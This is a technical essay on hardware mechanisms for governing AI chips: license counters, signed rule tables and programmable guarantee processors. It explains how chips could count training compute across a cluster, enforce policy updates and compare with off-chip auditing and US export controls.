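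A table also needs a default for requests that match no rule. Stopping them halts lawful work if the authorizer forgot a number format, while letting them continue allows an owner to look for combinations that the authorizer forgot. The RISC-V registers use both defaults, depending on the privilege level of the software making the request. On an AI chip, the rule constrains the chip's owner, which favours stopping.

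The chip also needs a default for when its rule table expires. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests giving each set of rules a fixed lifespan, after which the chip either stops or falls back on a baseline set. Petrie and Aarne consider a baseline that slows the chip but that nobody can revoke. They find it hard to choose how much to slow the chip, because the authorizer loses leverage if the chip stays fast, and the owner gains little from the baseline if the chip becomes very slow.

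Range checks catch some bad values. A chip that accepted only weights from 0.1 to 10 would reject a weight of zero, which would leave every matching operation uncounted. An authorizer who entered 400 for the pod's cap, thinking in gigabits, would slow the links a thousandfold. The chip could not reject that value without also ruling out the much lower caps that the table needs for links outside the pod, unless the designers had set a separate range for each group. Narrower ranges catch more mistakes but also restrict which policies can be set later.

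The fixed logic must also handle every value in the range. In the example, the chip stores the weight of 0.5 as 50 hundredths, so it multiplies 10¹⁸ operations by 50. The product, 5 × 10¹⁹, exceeds the 64-bit register's maximum of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If the circuit dropped the excess, it would count about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations against the owner's license instead of 5 × 10¹⁷. The authorizer could avoid the fault by using smaller weights but could not repair the circuit by issuing a new table.

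Some values cause problems only because of how the hardware behaves. Ma and Forzani rejected a fifth setting, the number of sets in the L2 cache, because at some points a deeper cut left the chip faster than a shallower one. With that setting, a signed table meant to tighten a limit could have loosened it. Settings also interact. If their effects were independent, two settings that each halve the chip's speed would together reduce it to a quarter. Most pairs slowed the chip less than independent effects would, because both settings restricted the same bottleneck, but a few slowed it more. During prefill, for example, a smaller L2 cache sends more requests to the chip's main memory, so slowing that memory as well has a larger effect. An authorizer would need measurements for each combination in use, which checking individual values would not provide.

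### A limit that spans many chips

Suppose a treaty forbids any training run of more than 10²⁵ operations, however many chips take part. A chip with the example table can count its own operations and identify its partners' groups. But it has no record of how much work those partners have done, or how much work went into the data they received from other chips.

The authorizer could approximate the rule by dividing the limit among 10,000 chips, giving each an allowance of 10²¹ operations. But the owner could evade the limit by adding another 10,000 chips to the run. A chip that had used up its allowance answering customers' questions would also stop, even though it had done no training. To apply the treaty's rule as written, a chip would need running totals from every chip that had contributed to the run, a record that Petrie and Aarne estimate at about 30 MB for a million sources. The 1 KB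 table has no room for those totals, and its fixed logic cannot combine them.

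## Running signed policy code on the chip

Applying one training limit across many chips requires each chip to store the other chips' totals and combine them. In the flexHEG proposals, a policy engine called the guarantee processor would do both and could also block the chip's work. A tamper-resistant enclosure would hold the processor and the chip together so that an owner could not simply cut the connection between them.

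An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), argued that the processor should be general-purpose so that policymakers can change the rules "without retooling the hardware", since nobody can predict all the rules they will want. Its examples include a cap on training FLOP, a limit on training dataset size, and a requirement to run standard safety tests during large training runs.

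The case for general-purpose computation is strongest for rules about the history of a job. For example, a rule about tests during training depends on what many chips have computed and in what order, and engineers cannot build fixed logic for it until someone has specified the tests. Requiring a valid license does not need a processor, because a license counter can already do it.

### What the processor can measure

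Petrie and Aarne list five sources of information: the chip's memory, its instructions, its network traffic, its performance counters and its power use.

Memory holds the model's parameters and intermediate results, so the processor could use it to check claims about a model's design or take snapshots for a later audit. The instructions arrive as kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs, and show which operations the owner has requested. They are good evidence only if the chip runs the kernels it receives. Network traffic shows how a job is spread across chips, which matters because a single chip in a large training run may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication.

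Performance counters give operation counts directly, but the chip itself reports them. Power use provides much less information about a job, but an owner can't easily falsify it without altering the hardware. Researchers are still working out how much they can infer from it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares an operator's declared workload with the current the GPU draws, and cites a public dataset in which some of the workloads declared as serving customers include hidden periods of training.

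The interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) concluded that if the chip's design is secret, the processor might not be able to rely on anything the chip reports. At a minimum, designers could route all incoming and outgoing data through the processor and count clock cycles there. Combining sources of information would also help, because an attacker would have to falsify all of them consistently.

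### Where the processor could sit

A processor running policy code has the best access to an AI chip's circuits when it sits on the same die, or piece of silicon. Nvidia reportedly already puts 10 to 40 small processors on each GPU, and one of them, the GPU System Processor, can reach everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. New firmware could in principle let such a processor run policy code. Attackers would also struggle to alter signals that never leave the die. But the designs are mostly proprietary, so a rival government would find it difficult to confirm that the processor does only what its makers say.

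A separate guarantee processor is easier to inspect and to reuse with different AI chips, but smugglers might divert the AI chips before anyone attaches it. Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing the two cryptographically so that neither the factory nor a thief could run the AI chip without the processor.

Petrie and Aarne consider the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre, the most promising part for outside engineers to modify. Current models handle up to 800 gigabits per second, contain programmable processors and encryption circuits, and can read an AI chip's memory directly. Cloud companies already use them as security boundaries. *SADRA* (2026), an access-control design for data centres whose machines share resources, gives Amazon's Nitro and Nvidia's BlueField as deployed examples. Software on the server can send requests to these cards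 but cannot change their security settings or bypass their checks. These systems defend against hostile software, but the owner of an AI chip could also open the case and tamper with the hardware.

A plug-in card would be easier to add. Trays in Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, have eight slots for storage drives, and a guarantee processor might fit in a spare one or replace the server's management module. In either position it could read the chip's memory over PCIe, but it would not sit on the main route for data, so an attacker could feed the processor false readings while the real work continued elsewhere. As of Petrie and Aarne's April 2025 report, Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, which encrypts a customer's work to hide it from the data centre's operator, also blocked other companies' devices from reading the memory this way.

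To prevent false readings, Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock, a component through which all data and instructions must pass on their way into or out of the chip. An interlock can treat the AI chip as a sealed box, observe everything that enters and leaves, and refuse to pass it on. The closer it sits to the chip's arithmetic circuits, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's 8-bit computing power it would take to encrypt and authenticate the traffic on each route:

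| Route | Traffic | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chip to its main memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |
| Chip to nearby chips (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| Chip to the server and wider network (PCIe) | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |

Dedicated encryption circuits would lower these costs. Putting the interlock in the network controller is the cheapest option, but it also misses the most traffic. In an NVL72, GPUs exchange data over NVLink without using the network controller, so the interlock could inspect only data that leaves the rack. It could treat the rack as one very large chip, but then the enclosure would have to protect all 72 GPUs.

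### Three ways to run a policy

A guarantee processor could run new policy code by replacing its whole firmware, loading native code beside the firmware, or interpreting restricted code.

With whole-firmware replacement, the processor has one signed program that contains its drivers, encryption software, update procedure and current rules. To change a rule, the authorizer signs a new program. The flexHEG reports specify this method. Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode for an update takes a complete firmware file as input, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also places the rules in the firmware.

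*GuardAIn* modifies the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A AI chip to confirm that nobody has tampered with a model's computation before the computation begins. This is meant to protect a customer's data and model from a malicious server, so the prototype shows that adding security logic through firmware is practical, but not that it can restrain the chip's owner.

With native code, the firmware stays in place and loads a separate signed module in the processor's own machine language. The module runs at full speed, but it can read or overwrite anything the firmware can unless the designers confine it, for example with memory-protection registers like those in RISC-V.

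If the policy code is interpreted, an interpreter in the firmware checks each instruction before carrying it out, so the policy never runs directly on the processor. A faulty policy can still return a wrong verdict, but it cannot overwrite the update procedure that the authorizer needs to replace the policy.

| Method | What an update replaces | What confines the new code | In the flexHEG proposals |
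|---|---|---|---|
| Whole firmware | All the processor's software | Only the hardware | Specified |
| Native module | The policy | Memory protection, if the designers include it | Left open |
| Interpreted code | The policy | The interpreter | Left open |

The strongest hint that the policy would be separate from the firmware comes from *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025), a talk by the researcher who developed the original concept. He contrasted a policy built into the firmware with one that the authorizer could update "every 10 minutes maybe", fast enough to respond to an emergency. A processor that replaced its whole firmware that often would probably spend too much time restarting. But Dalrymple spoke only of authenticated "rule sets", which could mean a table of values, native code or interpreted code.

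The choice of processor is also open. Petrie and colleagues asked whether there was any good reason not to use three FPGAs and have them vote on each verdict. FPGAs are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, so a new policy could be a new arrangement of circuits. This would be closest to replacing the whole firmware.

### What an interpreter adds

eBPF, the best-known system for running restricted code in a sensitive place, lets administrators add small programs to the core of the Linux operating system without rebuilding it. *gpu_ext* (2025) extends eBPF to GPUs so administrators can change how the system manages them. It contains most of the parts a policy interpreter would need, though it is not a governance proposal.

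The first is a loader, which on an AI chip would check a policy's signatures and version number, confirm that the code fits in its reserved space, and switch from the old policy to the new one between decisions. Linux's loader also includes a verifier, which examines each program before it runs and rejects any that might, for instance, read memory that does not belong to it.

The policy also needs a code format, which defines a set of instructions and exactly what each one does. People who write policies for gpu_ext use eBPF instructions instead of the GPU's machine language. A shared format would let an authorizer sign one policy for chips from several manufacturers, if each chip had a compatible interpreter.

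Limits on time and memory keep a policy from occupying the processor indefinitely. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will finish (the halting problem), so the Linux verifier accepts only loops with a limit it can establish in advance. An interpreter can instead count steps and cut the policy off when it reaches its budget. Designers then have to choose whether the chip stops or continues without a verdict, as they do when no entry in a rule table matches. gpu_ext also limits the memory and threads that a policy may use at each point where it runs.

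Finally, a policy needs calls into the hardware, because without them it could only do arithmetic on its own data. An interpreter for an AI chip might offer calls such as "read this chip's operation count", "check this signature" and "block this transfer". The set of calls limits what later policies can do. If the designers leave out a call for reading power use, no policy can take power into account until a firmware update adds one. Some calls are too dangerous to offer. For example, gpu_ext forbids policies from making the whole GPU wait at a common barrier.

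gpu_ext departs from a pure interpreter in one way. It compiles policies into the GPU's machine language, which makes them faster but adds the compiler to the trusted computing base. Its security assumptions also differ from those of usage control. *gpu_ext* trusts the administrator who loads a policy and guards against mistakes in the code, whereas on a licensed AI chip the administrator works for the owner whom the policy restrains. It is evidence that engineers can contain faulty policy code on a GPU, but it provides no defence against an owner who tampers with the loader.

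*The Fabric Is the Cluster Driver* (2026) uses eBPF to manage how data moves among GPUs, network cards and switches, which brings eBPF closer to the network controller that Petrie and Aarne favour. The team built the network-card part on Nvidia's BlueField and confirmed that the policy code compiles there, but they only modelled the switch because they had no suitable programmable switch firmware.

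### Counting operations across many chips

A cap on total training computation is the best example of what policy code could add. The cap covers every operation that contributed to a model, wherever it took place, so each chip needs information about the work done on other chips. Petrie and Aarne sketch a design in which the interlock attaches a record of past work to all the data it sends. Petrie and colleagues had earlier called such records "receipts".

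A single running total would be the simplest record, but it counts some work twice. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one chip performs 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends the new result back with a total of 3,000. The first chip adds this to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 between them. If the first chip then returned the result without doing any more work, the second would add 5,000 to its own 3,000 and get 8,000. Chips in a training run exchange results at every step, so repeated double counting would soon make the total meaningless.

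Keeping the larger of the two totals instead of adding them would undercount the computation. If two chips each performed 2,000 FLOP in parallel and then combined their results, the recorded total would be 2,000 FLOP instead of 4,000.

Petrie and Aarne's solution is a log with a separate entry for each source:

1. The owner switches the chip off for long enough to clear its memory, then switches it on.
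2. The interlock creates a new session identifier for the chip and sets that session's count to zero. The count rises as the chip works.
3. Whenever the chip sends data, the interlock attaches its entire log.
4. When data arrives, the interlock reads the attached log. It adds any source it has not seen before, and for each source it already knows, it keeps the higher count.

The sum of the entries is the total. Keeping the higher count works because each entry describes one source, and a source's count can only rise, so the higher figure is simply the more recent one. With the two chips labelled A and B, the example runs as follows:

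| Event | A's single total | B's single total | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOP | 2,000 | 0 | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | 2,000 | 2,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 FLOP | 2,000 | 3,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | 5,000 | 3,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

A's log now adds up to 3,000, the right answer, and sending the same data back and forth would not change it.

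Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session identifier, 12 bytes for the count and one bit for the type of source. A million sources therefore take about 28 MB, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30 MB. A link of 400 gigabits per second carries that in 0.6 milliseconds. This adds little to the gigabytes that chips exchange in a training step, but a log of that size would be about 30 times as large as a one-megabyte message. Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips at intermediate points in the network could summarise groups of sources.

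To enforce the treaty limit of 10²⁵ operations from the earlier example, the policy would add up the operations in the log before the chip combined new data with its own, and block the step if the total exceeded the limit. Adding another 10,000 chips would no longer help the owner get around the limit, because their work would appear in the log. A chip that had been running a model for customers could restart with a count of zero and join a training run.

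But that restart creates a loophole. An owner could save a half-trained model, restart every chip, and reload it as if it were ordinary outside data. The log therefore has to list outside data as a source, with its size and a 32-byte hash. Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to handle this data. An auditor could inspect samples and sign the hash to confirm that the data came from people, not an earlier training run. Otherwise, the chip could refuse the data until a set time after someone has recorded its hash, for example on a public blockchain.

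With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, an owner who wanted to reach 10²⁷ FLOP would need ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months of waiting. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and give 30 months.) A delay of a few seconds might be enough against chips that secretly work in parallel, since these chips need to exchange data at every step. The policy could let in small amounts of unexplained data without delay, as long as it tallied them.

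A chip could also keep working while it sends a long result, so the log at the start of the transmission would be out of date by the end. Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock add a margin to the count in advance and halt the transmission if the chip uses up that margin.

Engineers could build all of this as fixed circuits if they had the specification before designing the chip. The argument for code is that the details would probably have to change afterward. Owners would look for new ways to disguise old work as outside data, and the authorizer would need to adjust the delays, the exemptions and the evidence it accepts from auditors.

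A practical design would probably merge log entries in native code or in a circuit, and use interpreted policy code to determine what happens with the result. If an interpreter carries out 100 million instructions per second and needs 20 to merge one entry, merging a million entries would take 0.2 seconds, more than 300 times as long as receiving them.

The method depends on an accurate count of each chip's own operations, which Petrie and Aarne assume rather than demonstrate. They suggest getting this count from performance counters, an analysis of the kernels or an estimate based on power use. If an owner could make every chip report half its work, the combined log would also show half the true total.

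### Recording every operation

A FLOP log cannot show whether a developer used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or ran a required safety test. To enforce rules about either, the guarantee processors would need a compute graph, which records each operation, the data it used and the result it produced.

The record grows quickly. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that a chip runs ten kernels a second and that each takes 1 KB to describe. The total for 100,000 chips is

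100,000 × 10 per second × 1 KB = 1 GB per second.

For 100,000 chips, the compute graph would take up about 7.8 million GB over a 90-day training run. The FLOP log would take up about 3 MB, because it would grow only when new sources appeared, not with every operation. With a million chips, the compute graph would grow by 10 GB per second, faster than a solid-state drive can store it.

No single processor could therefore keep a copy of the whole graph, but each could keep its own chip's part, about 78 GB over the 90 days. The processors would then have to check the rule together by exchanging summaries of the relevant parts, perhaps each time the developer saved a snapshot of the model. Petrie and Aarne do not give a general method for making those summaries, which would differ from rule to rule.

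A developer could declare the graph before the job starts or while it runs. Declaring it in advance lets the processors reject a forbidden job before it uses any computing power. Dalrymple describes a version in which the processors check the plan for the entire cluster once, and each then confirms only that its own chip's work is part of that plan. But many current language models use a mixture-of-experts design, which routes each word to certain parts of the model as it runs, so nobody can list the exact operations beforehand.

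Logging operations as they happen avoids this difficulty. It also avoids a limit on advance checks. Under Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about what arbitrary programs will do. A log contains only what the chips did, not the branches they might have taken. Petrie and Aarne recommend this approach for ambitious research, but expect it to need a great deal of work before anyone can deploy it.

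The guarantee processors must also confirm that the record is true. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each one recompute randomly chosen parts of its chip's results. Largely for this reason, they would like each processor to be as powerful as one streaming multiprocessor, the basic computing unit of an Nvidia GPU. They count 192 of these on a Blackwell chip, so the guarantee processor would have about 1/192 of the chip's computing power, although they say less might be workable.

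That is a lot for a device that also has to be simple enough to inspect. On a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, 1/192 is about five trillion, thousands of times what a small control processor can do. But it would make random checks effective. Suppose the processor recomputes one operation in 192, and the owner cannot predict which. An owner who falsified n operations would escape detection with probability

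(191/192)ⁿ,

which is 59 per cent for 100 operations and about 0.5 per cent for 1,000. At ten kernels a second, a chip would run 1,000 in less than two minutes.

A cheaper approach would classify jobs from measurements such as power use, memory use and traffic between chips, without requiring declarations. The policy could even use a language model on secure hardware inside the data centre to review the logs. However, classification produces false alarms, and an owner could keep altering a forbidden job until the classifier accepted it. Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, but rival states would be unlikely to accept secret policy code on their chips. Petrie and Aarne point out that updates would help here, because an improved classifier could re-examine old logs and might catch an owner who had deceived an earlier version.

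### Installing an update and forcing it

Petrie and colleagues intended the policy code to be open source, so that an owner could compile it and confirm that the result matched the file the authorizer had signed. The installation would then follow the usual pattern for signed firmware:

1. The authorizer's members sign a hash of the new firmware file. The design allows k-of-n approval.
2. The owner obtains the file and the signatures through any channel and passes them to the guarantee processor.
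3. The processor computes the hash itself and checks each signature against its list of accepted signers. It counts each signer only once.
4. If enough signatures are valid, the processor accepts the file, and secure boot and rollback protection apply from then on.

An update can also change the list of signers or the number of signatures that future updates need. One government could therefore start the system and later hand control to a group of governments without replacing any hardware.

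This procedure protects the processor from unauthorized updates but does not force owners to install authorized ones. That hardly matters if the processor only produces attestations, because each one includes the version of the rules the chip followed, and an inspector can reject attestations made under an old version. But if the processor is supposed to enforce the rules, an owner could avoid a stricter version by not installing it.

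Petrie and Aarne's remedy, as with rule tables, is to block any chip that lacks a current license or runs rules older than that license's minimum version. Suppose a chip receives a three-month license on March 1 requiring at least version 8 of the rules, and the authorizer publishes a stricter version 9 on March 2. The owner can continue under version 8 until June 1. The next license requires version 9, so the owner must then install it or lose use of the chip. If a fleet's renewal dates were spread evenly over the three months, half the chips would still be running the old rules after six and a half weeks.

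Measuring the period in clock cycles would weaken the remedy, because an owner could leave some chips idle, with most of their cycles unused, and run them under the old rules years later. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to reveal such chips. A real-time clock would solve the problem more directly, but it would need a battery and protection from tampering inside the enclosure. As with Petrie's firmware counter, neither measure would work on a chip whose firmware has a flaw that lets its owner skip the license check.

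Shorter periods reduce the delay but require more deliveries. Dalrymple's ten-minute schedule would mean 52,560 updates a year, compared with four on a three-month schedule. He proposes broadcasting them through a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction, so that the chips could receive rules without giving anyone a channel for spying on their work. But if missing an update stopped a chip, a failure of more than ten minutes would halt every chip that depended on the broadcast. Petrie and colleagues would make the interval programmable, so that it could be long in normal times and short during a crisis.

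### Prototypes

The 2024 memo expressed hope for "compelling prototypes" of the complete system by the end of 2025. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that a proof of concept was under way. Its builders were using off-the-shelf components and open-source designs, for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a working prototype, but it relied on detailed power measurements and lacked the access to data and instructions that the interlock would have.

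No team appears to have published a prototype of the full guarantee processor in 2026. In July, Koopmanschap and Barten still treated flexHEG as one of several proposed ways to automate enforcement on the chip. Four of the eight international proposals they compared included some form of on-chip verification.

Recent work has moved towards equipment outside the chip, which does not require a manufacturer's help. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proposes the device most similar to the interlock, a "Secure Gateway Device" that would tap an AI cluster's network cables and record the traffic in a way that rival parties could both trust. The design is only a schematic. The device would collect evidence for inspectors, who would examine it later and decide whether a job had broken the rules.

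## Which rule changes each design can absorb

Policy code can express more rules than a rule table can, and a rule table can express more than a license counter. Whether the extra flexibility is worth having depends on which rule changes an authorizer will want to make after the chip is sold. The comparison table shows how each design handles seven plausible changes, assuming that nobody can alter the circuits and that the authorizer sends only the kind of message each design accepts.

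| Change | License counter | Rule table | Policy engine | What the chip must measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw one chip's permission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only its own use |
| Raise a compute limit | Yes, with more licenses | Yes | Yes | Operations or clock cycles |
| Count a new low-precision format | No | If the hardware reports that format separately | Yes, at least by estimate | Operations by format |
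| Cap cluster size | No | If the logic controls the links | Yes, if it controls the links | Partners' identities and traffic |
| Limit training compute across chips | No | No | Yes | Operations and the source of all incoming data |
| Tell training from inference | No | Only by a proxy, such as link speed | Partly | Traffic, memory use, power, kernels |
| Replace a signature algorithm | No | No | Yes, except in the start-up check | Nothing |

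In all three designs, the authorizer withdraws permission by ceasing to issue licenses and letting the chip's allowance run out. A policy engine could also obey a signed order to stop at once, but an owner who expected such an order would not deliver it to the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* relies on expiring permission because nobody can reliably signal a shielded, offline chip in an unknown place. Longer licenses therefore make withdrawal slower.

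Raising a limit is just as easy. With Petrie's example licenses, moving the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP would mean allowing about 175,000 licenses for one training run instead of 17,500. Regulators would probably change amounts more often than anything else. Ansari notes that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a tenfold rise in the limit keeps up for only about 20 months. Better training methods are a reason to lower the limit, because they reduce the computation needed for a given ability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests revising the limit when a model matches earlier performance with less computation. A counter can also absorb a cut, but only from the next license, because the authorizer cannot take back an allowance it has granted.

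A new number format is harder to absorb, because nobody can add arithmetic circuits to a finished chip. If software imitates the format with the chip's existing operations, the chip counts those operations as usual and the rule needs no change. The harder case is when the chip already has circuits for a format, such as 4-bit, that developers learn to use for training only after the sale.

If owners switched from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, a counter that measures clock cycles would undercount their computation. Petrie and Aarne put the H100 at 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, about twice its 16-bit speed, so one license covers about twice as much 8-bit work. The authorizer could halve every license, but owners who still used 16-bit arithmetic would lose half their computation. A table can set different deduction rates for the two formats if the measuring circuit reports them separately.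 If the circuit reports only a combined total, policy code could still estimate the split from the kernels the chip runs or the power it draws. A table's fixed logic could do this only if its designers had planned for it.

Cluster caps can go out of date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites a 2025 Google DeepMind result in which researchers trained models with about a hundredth of the network bandwidth previously needed and got comparable performance. In the earlier worked table, the authorizer could respond by cutting the cap from 100 Mb/s to 1 Mb/s. A cap fixed in the circuit would have lost much of its effect.

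Petrie and Aarne also describe a way to cap cluster size directly. Before a job starts, the operator declares which chips will send data to which. Each guarantee processor requests permission from an outside governance system to send data to the partners on its list. The system returns the partners' public keys and a signed approval, which can include limits on bandwidth and time. The processor then encrypts its outgoing data with a session key that it shares only with those partners. The chip follows the same steps for every job, so fixed logic could carry them out. The governance system could approve clusters of 1,000 chips one month and 500 the next without changing anything on the chip.

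Enforcing a limit on total training computation requires the log of sources described earlier. Only policy code, or a circuit built specifically for that rule, can keep such a log.

Telling training from inference is difficult even with code, because no single measurement separates them. Ansari reports that researchers have trained classifiers to recognise AI training from power, network traffic, memory bandwidth and processor core activity. In cooperative data centres, the classifiers distinguished it from other computing jobs with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on operators who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when an operator spreads training over several cloud providers.

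Even a classifier that is 95 per cent accurate would stop many lawful jobs if the chip acted on its output. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are forbidden training runs and the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about both forbidden and lawful jobs. It catches 95 of the forbidden runs but also stops 495 lawful jobs, so about five alarms in six are false. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a developer could contest a false alarm without revealing the real job by constructing a small, harmless job that triggers the same alarm.

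They also describe a stricter approach that needs less guesswork. The chip would accept work only through an approved programming framework, which could leave out the functions that forbidden jobs need. For example, an inference-only framework might have no function for updating a model's parameters. This avoids most classification errors, but developers would have to rewrite their software to fit the framework, and someone would have to update the framework as methods changed.

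### The cost of a mistake in silicon

Correcting a rule built into the circuits requires a new generation of chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate how long that takes for integrated flexHEG hardware, and the same reasoning applies to a counter. Adding the change to all the leading designs might take one to four years. After the new chips go on sale, the old ones remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, according to the research group Epoch AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin serious work. If they began in January 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones between about September 2030 and November 2034.

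The second part of the estimate depends on rapid growth, because old chips lose their importance only if companies keep installing far more computing power than they had before. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this can continue long after 2030, since data centres would need a significant share of the world's electricity. Slower growth would lengthen the wait. According to Ansari, CNAS allowed eighteen months to four years for development and a further four years for widespread deployment, or five and a half to eight years in total.

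Chips that have been replaced by newer ones can also still train models that would have been at the frontier a few years earlier, under whatever rule is built into their circuits.

These figures support programmable designs only for mistakes that code can correct. If the designers of a policy engine forget to measure traffic on one of the chip's links, the correction takes as long as it would for a counter. The figures also overstate the risk of a simple counter, because the amounts most likely to change are set in licenses rather than built into the chip.

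### Deciding off the chip

A defender of the license counter can also argue that the chip needs no policy code, because the authorizer can apply any rule it likes using its own staff and computers, then grant or withhold a license. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* assumes this division of work. It specifies how a chip checks a license but not how an authorizer decides whether to issue one.

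Petrie and Aarne describe such an arrangement for existing chips. The regulator would renew the licenses only if evidence given to auditors showed that the owner's recent work complied with the rules. Some of the evidence could come from trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can prove which software they loaded. In a system that the company EQTY Lab is developing, keys inside the server's processors sign a record of the software present at the start, and a temporary key signs the code and data that the operator loads later.

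Such a record does not by itself stop an owner from running something else outside the protected area, but it is more useful when combined with a counter. If a site has used licenses for 10²² operations and its records cover only 9 × 10²¹, the auditor knows that a tenth of the work is unrecorded and can refuse to renew the licenses until the owner accounts for it.

This reply is strong on adaptability, since an authorizer can change an office procedure in a day. It is weaker on speed of enforcement, because an off-chip decision takes effect only at the next renewal, whereas a policy engine can block a forbidden step before it happens. With Petrie's 6.6-day licenses, 100,000 chips running at 10¹⁵ operations per second each could perform 5.7 × 10²⁵ operations before anyone reviewed their work, more than five times the EU's threshold. One-day licenses would reduce the total to 8.6 × 10²⁴, just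 under the threshold.

The difference between the two designs is smaller for a new rule, because a chip's owner can ignore new policy code until the next license requires it. Both designs therefore adapt only as fast as licenses are renewed.

Shorter licenses also have to be issued more often. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* bases one calculation on a million chips, each with 1,000 blocks that need two licenses a day. That comes to two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 per second. Computers could sign them at that rate, but officials could review only whole sites or owners, not individual licenses.

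#### Confidentiality

Off-chip rules are weakest when the authorizer needs to know what a job was. In the simplest audit that Petrie and Aarne describe, the hardware stores hashes of the chip's memory at random moments. The developer later gives the auditor the full memory contents from those moments, and the code and data that explain how each state led to the next. This would give the auditor the developer's model and much of its training method. The audit would also take skilled engineers a long time.

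Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to reduce this problem. The developer could keep the records and release them only after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder, or the regulator could receive them once the methods were no longer commercially sensitive. Both would delay the discovery of a violation, so neither suits a decision that the authorizer must make every week.

A policy engine can check the records inside the data centre and release only a signed verdict. This is the best argument for programmable hardware between rival states, which would not show each other their models. But the engine does not have to be on the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne list one option in which the chip only measures and enforces, while separate equipment outside the server checks whether the rule is being followed. Engineers could replace that equipment without waiting for a new generation of AI chips,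 although both sides would still have to trust it and the measurements it received.

#### Disconnected sites

A site without an internet connection can receive licenses on a storage device, so a plain counter works there. Off-chip rules also require evidence to be sent out of the site. For a limit on total use, the evidence is a few numbers per chip. For a rule about the content of training, it could be the full record of operations, which came to 7.8 million GB in the earlier calculation for 100,000 chips over 90 days. The operator of a secret facility would be very unlikely to agree to release that record.

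Policy code handles such sites better because it can receive new rules through a one-way link, apply them to records that never leave, and allow or block the work itself. Counters that require a fresh nonce cannot renew over a one-way link, because every renewal begins with a message from the chip.

#### The authorizer's judgment

With off-chip rules, an owner can't check the authorizer's stated reason for refusing a license. If policy code is published, the owner can read it and work out in advance what the chip will allow, but only until the next update. The authorizer in the flexHEG design can also withhold licenses or sign new code, so the owner still depends on its judgment once the current license runs out. Requiring several parties to approve each decision would reduce this dependence in either design.

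Off-chip accounting also depends on how well the authorizer can judge what owners tell it. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to use 80 per cent of a data centre for inference and 20 per cent for training, when all of it is training one model. Another developer might present successive stages of one large run as several unrelated jobs. An authorizer that distrusted all such claims could cap each owner's total licenses at 10²⁵ operations, but a company with 100,000 chips would reach that cap in 28 hours, even if it used them only for inference.

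### A check against US export rules

Changes to the US rules on chip exports since 2022 are a useful test of the two designs because officials made them without regard to what a chip could enforce. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips above certain performance thresholds. Nvidia then sold versions of its chips with slower links to stay below the link-speed threshold. In October 2023 the department redrew the thresholds and dropped the one for link speed, which restricted those versions too.

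Both rules depended on the chip's model, which an authorizer can look up from the chip's identity. They applied to sales, but a government with license counters could have extended them to chips already abroad. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists a new export rule and a chip's move to a prohibited country among the grounds for refusing renewal. Designers who read the 2022 rule might have built a rule table that could slow a chip's links to bring it under the threshold, but a year later that setting would no longer have affected the chip's legal status.

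The third change loosened the rules. In January 2026 the Commerce Department moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU one generation behind the most advanced, and for comparable chips (Tang and Tran, 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*). Total shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent shipments to US users. Sellers had to identify the eventual users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorized people from using the chips remotely.

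A chip cannot detect how many others the manufacturer has shipped or who is renting it. An authorizer could learn these things from sales records and customer lists and renew licenses accordingly, so an ordinary counter would be enough. But the records could be false. Buyers might redirect the chips, and Tang and Tran point out that shell companies can hide who benefits. Policy code would not help much, since the same calculations can serve a military user or a civilian one.

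For these three rule changes, policy code would have added almost nothing to a license counter with a well-informed authorizer. This is partly because officials had no on-chip mechanisms, so they wrote rules around facts they could collect elsewhere.

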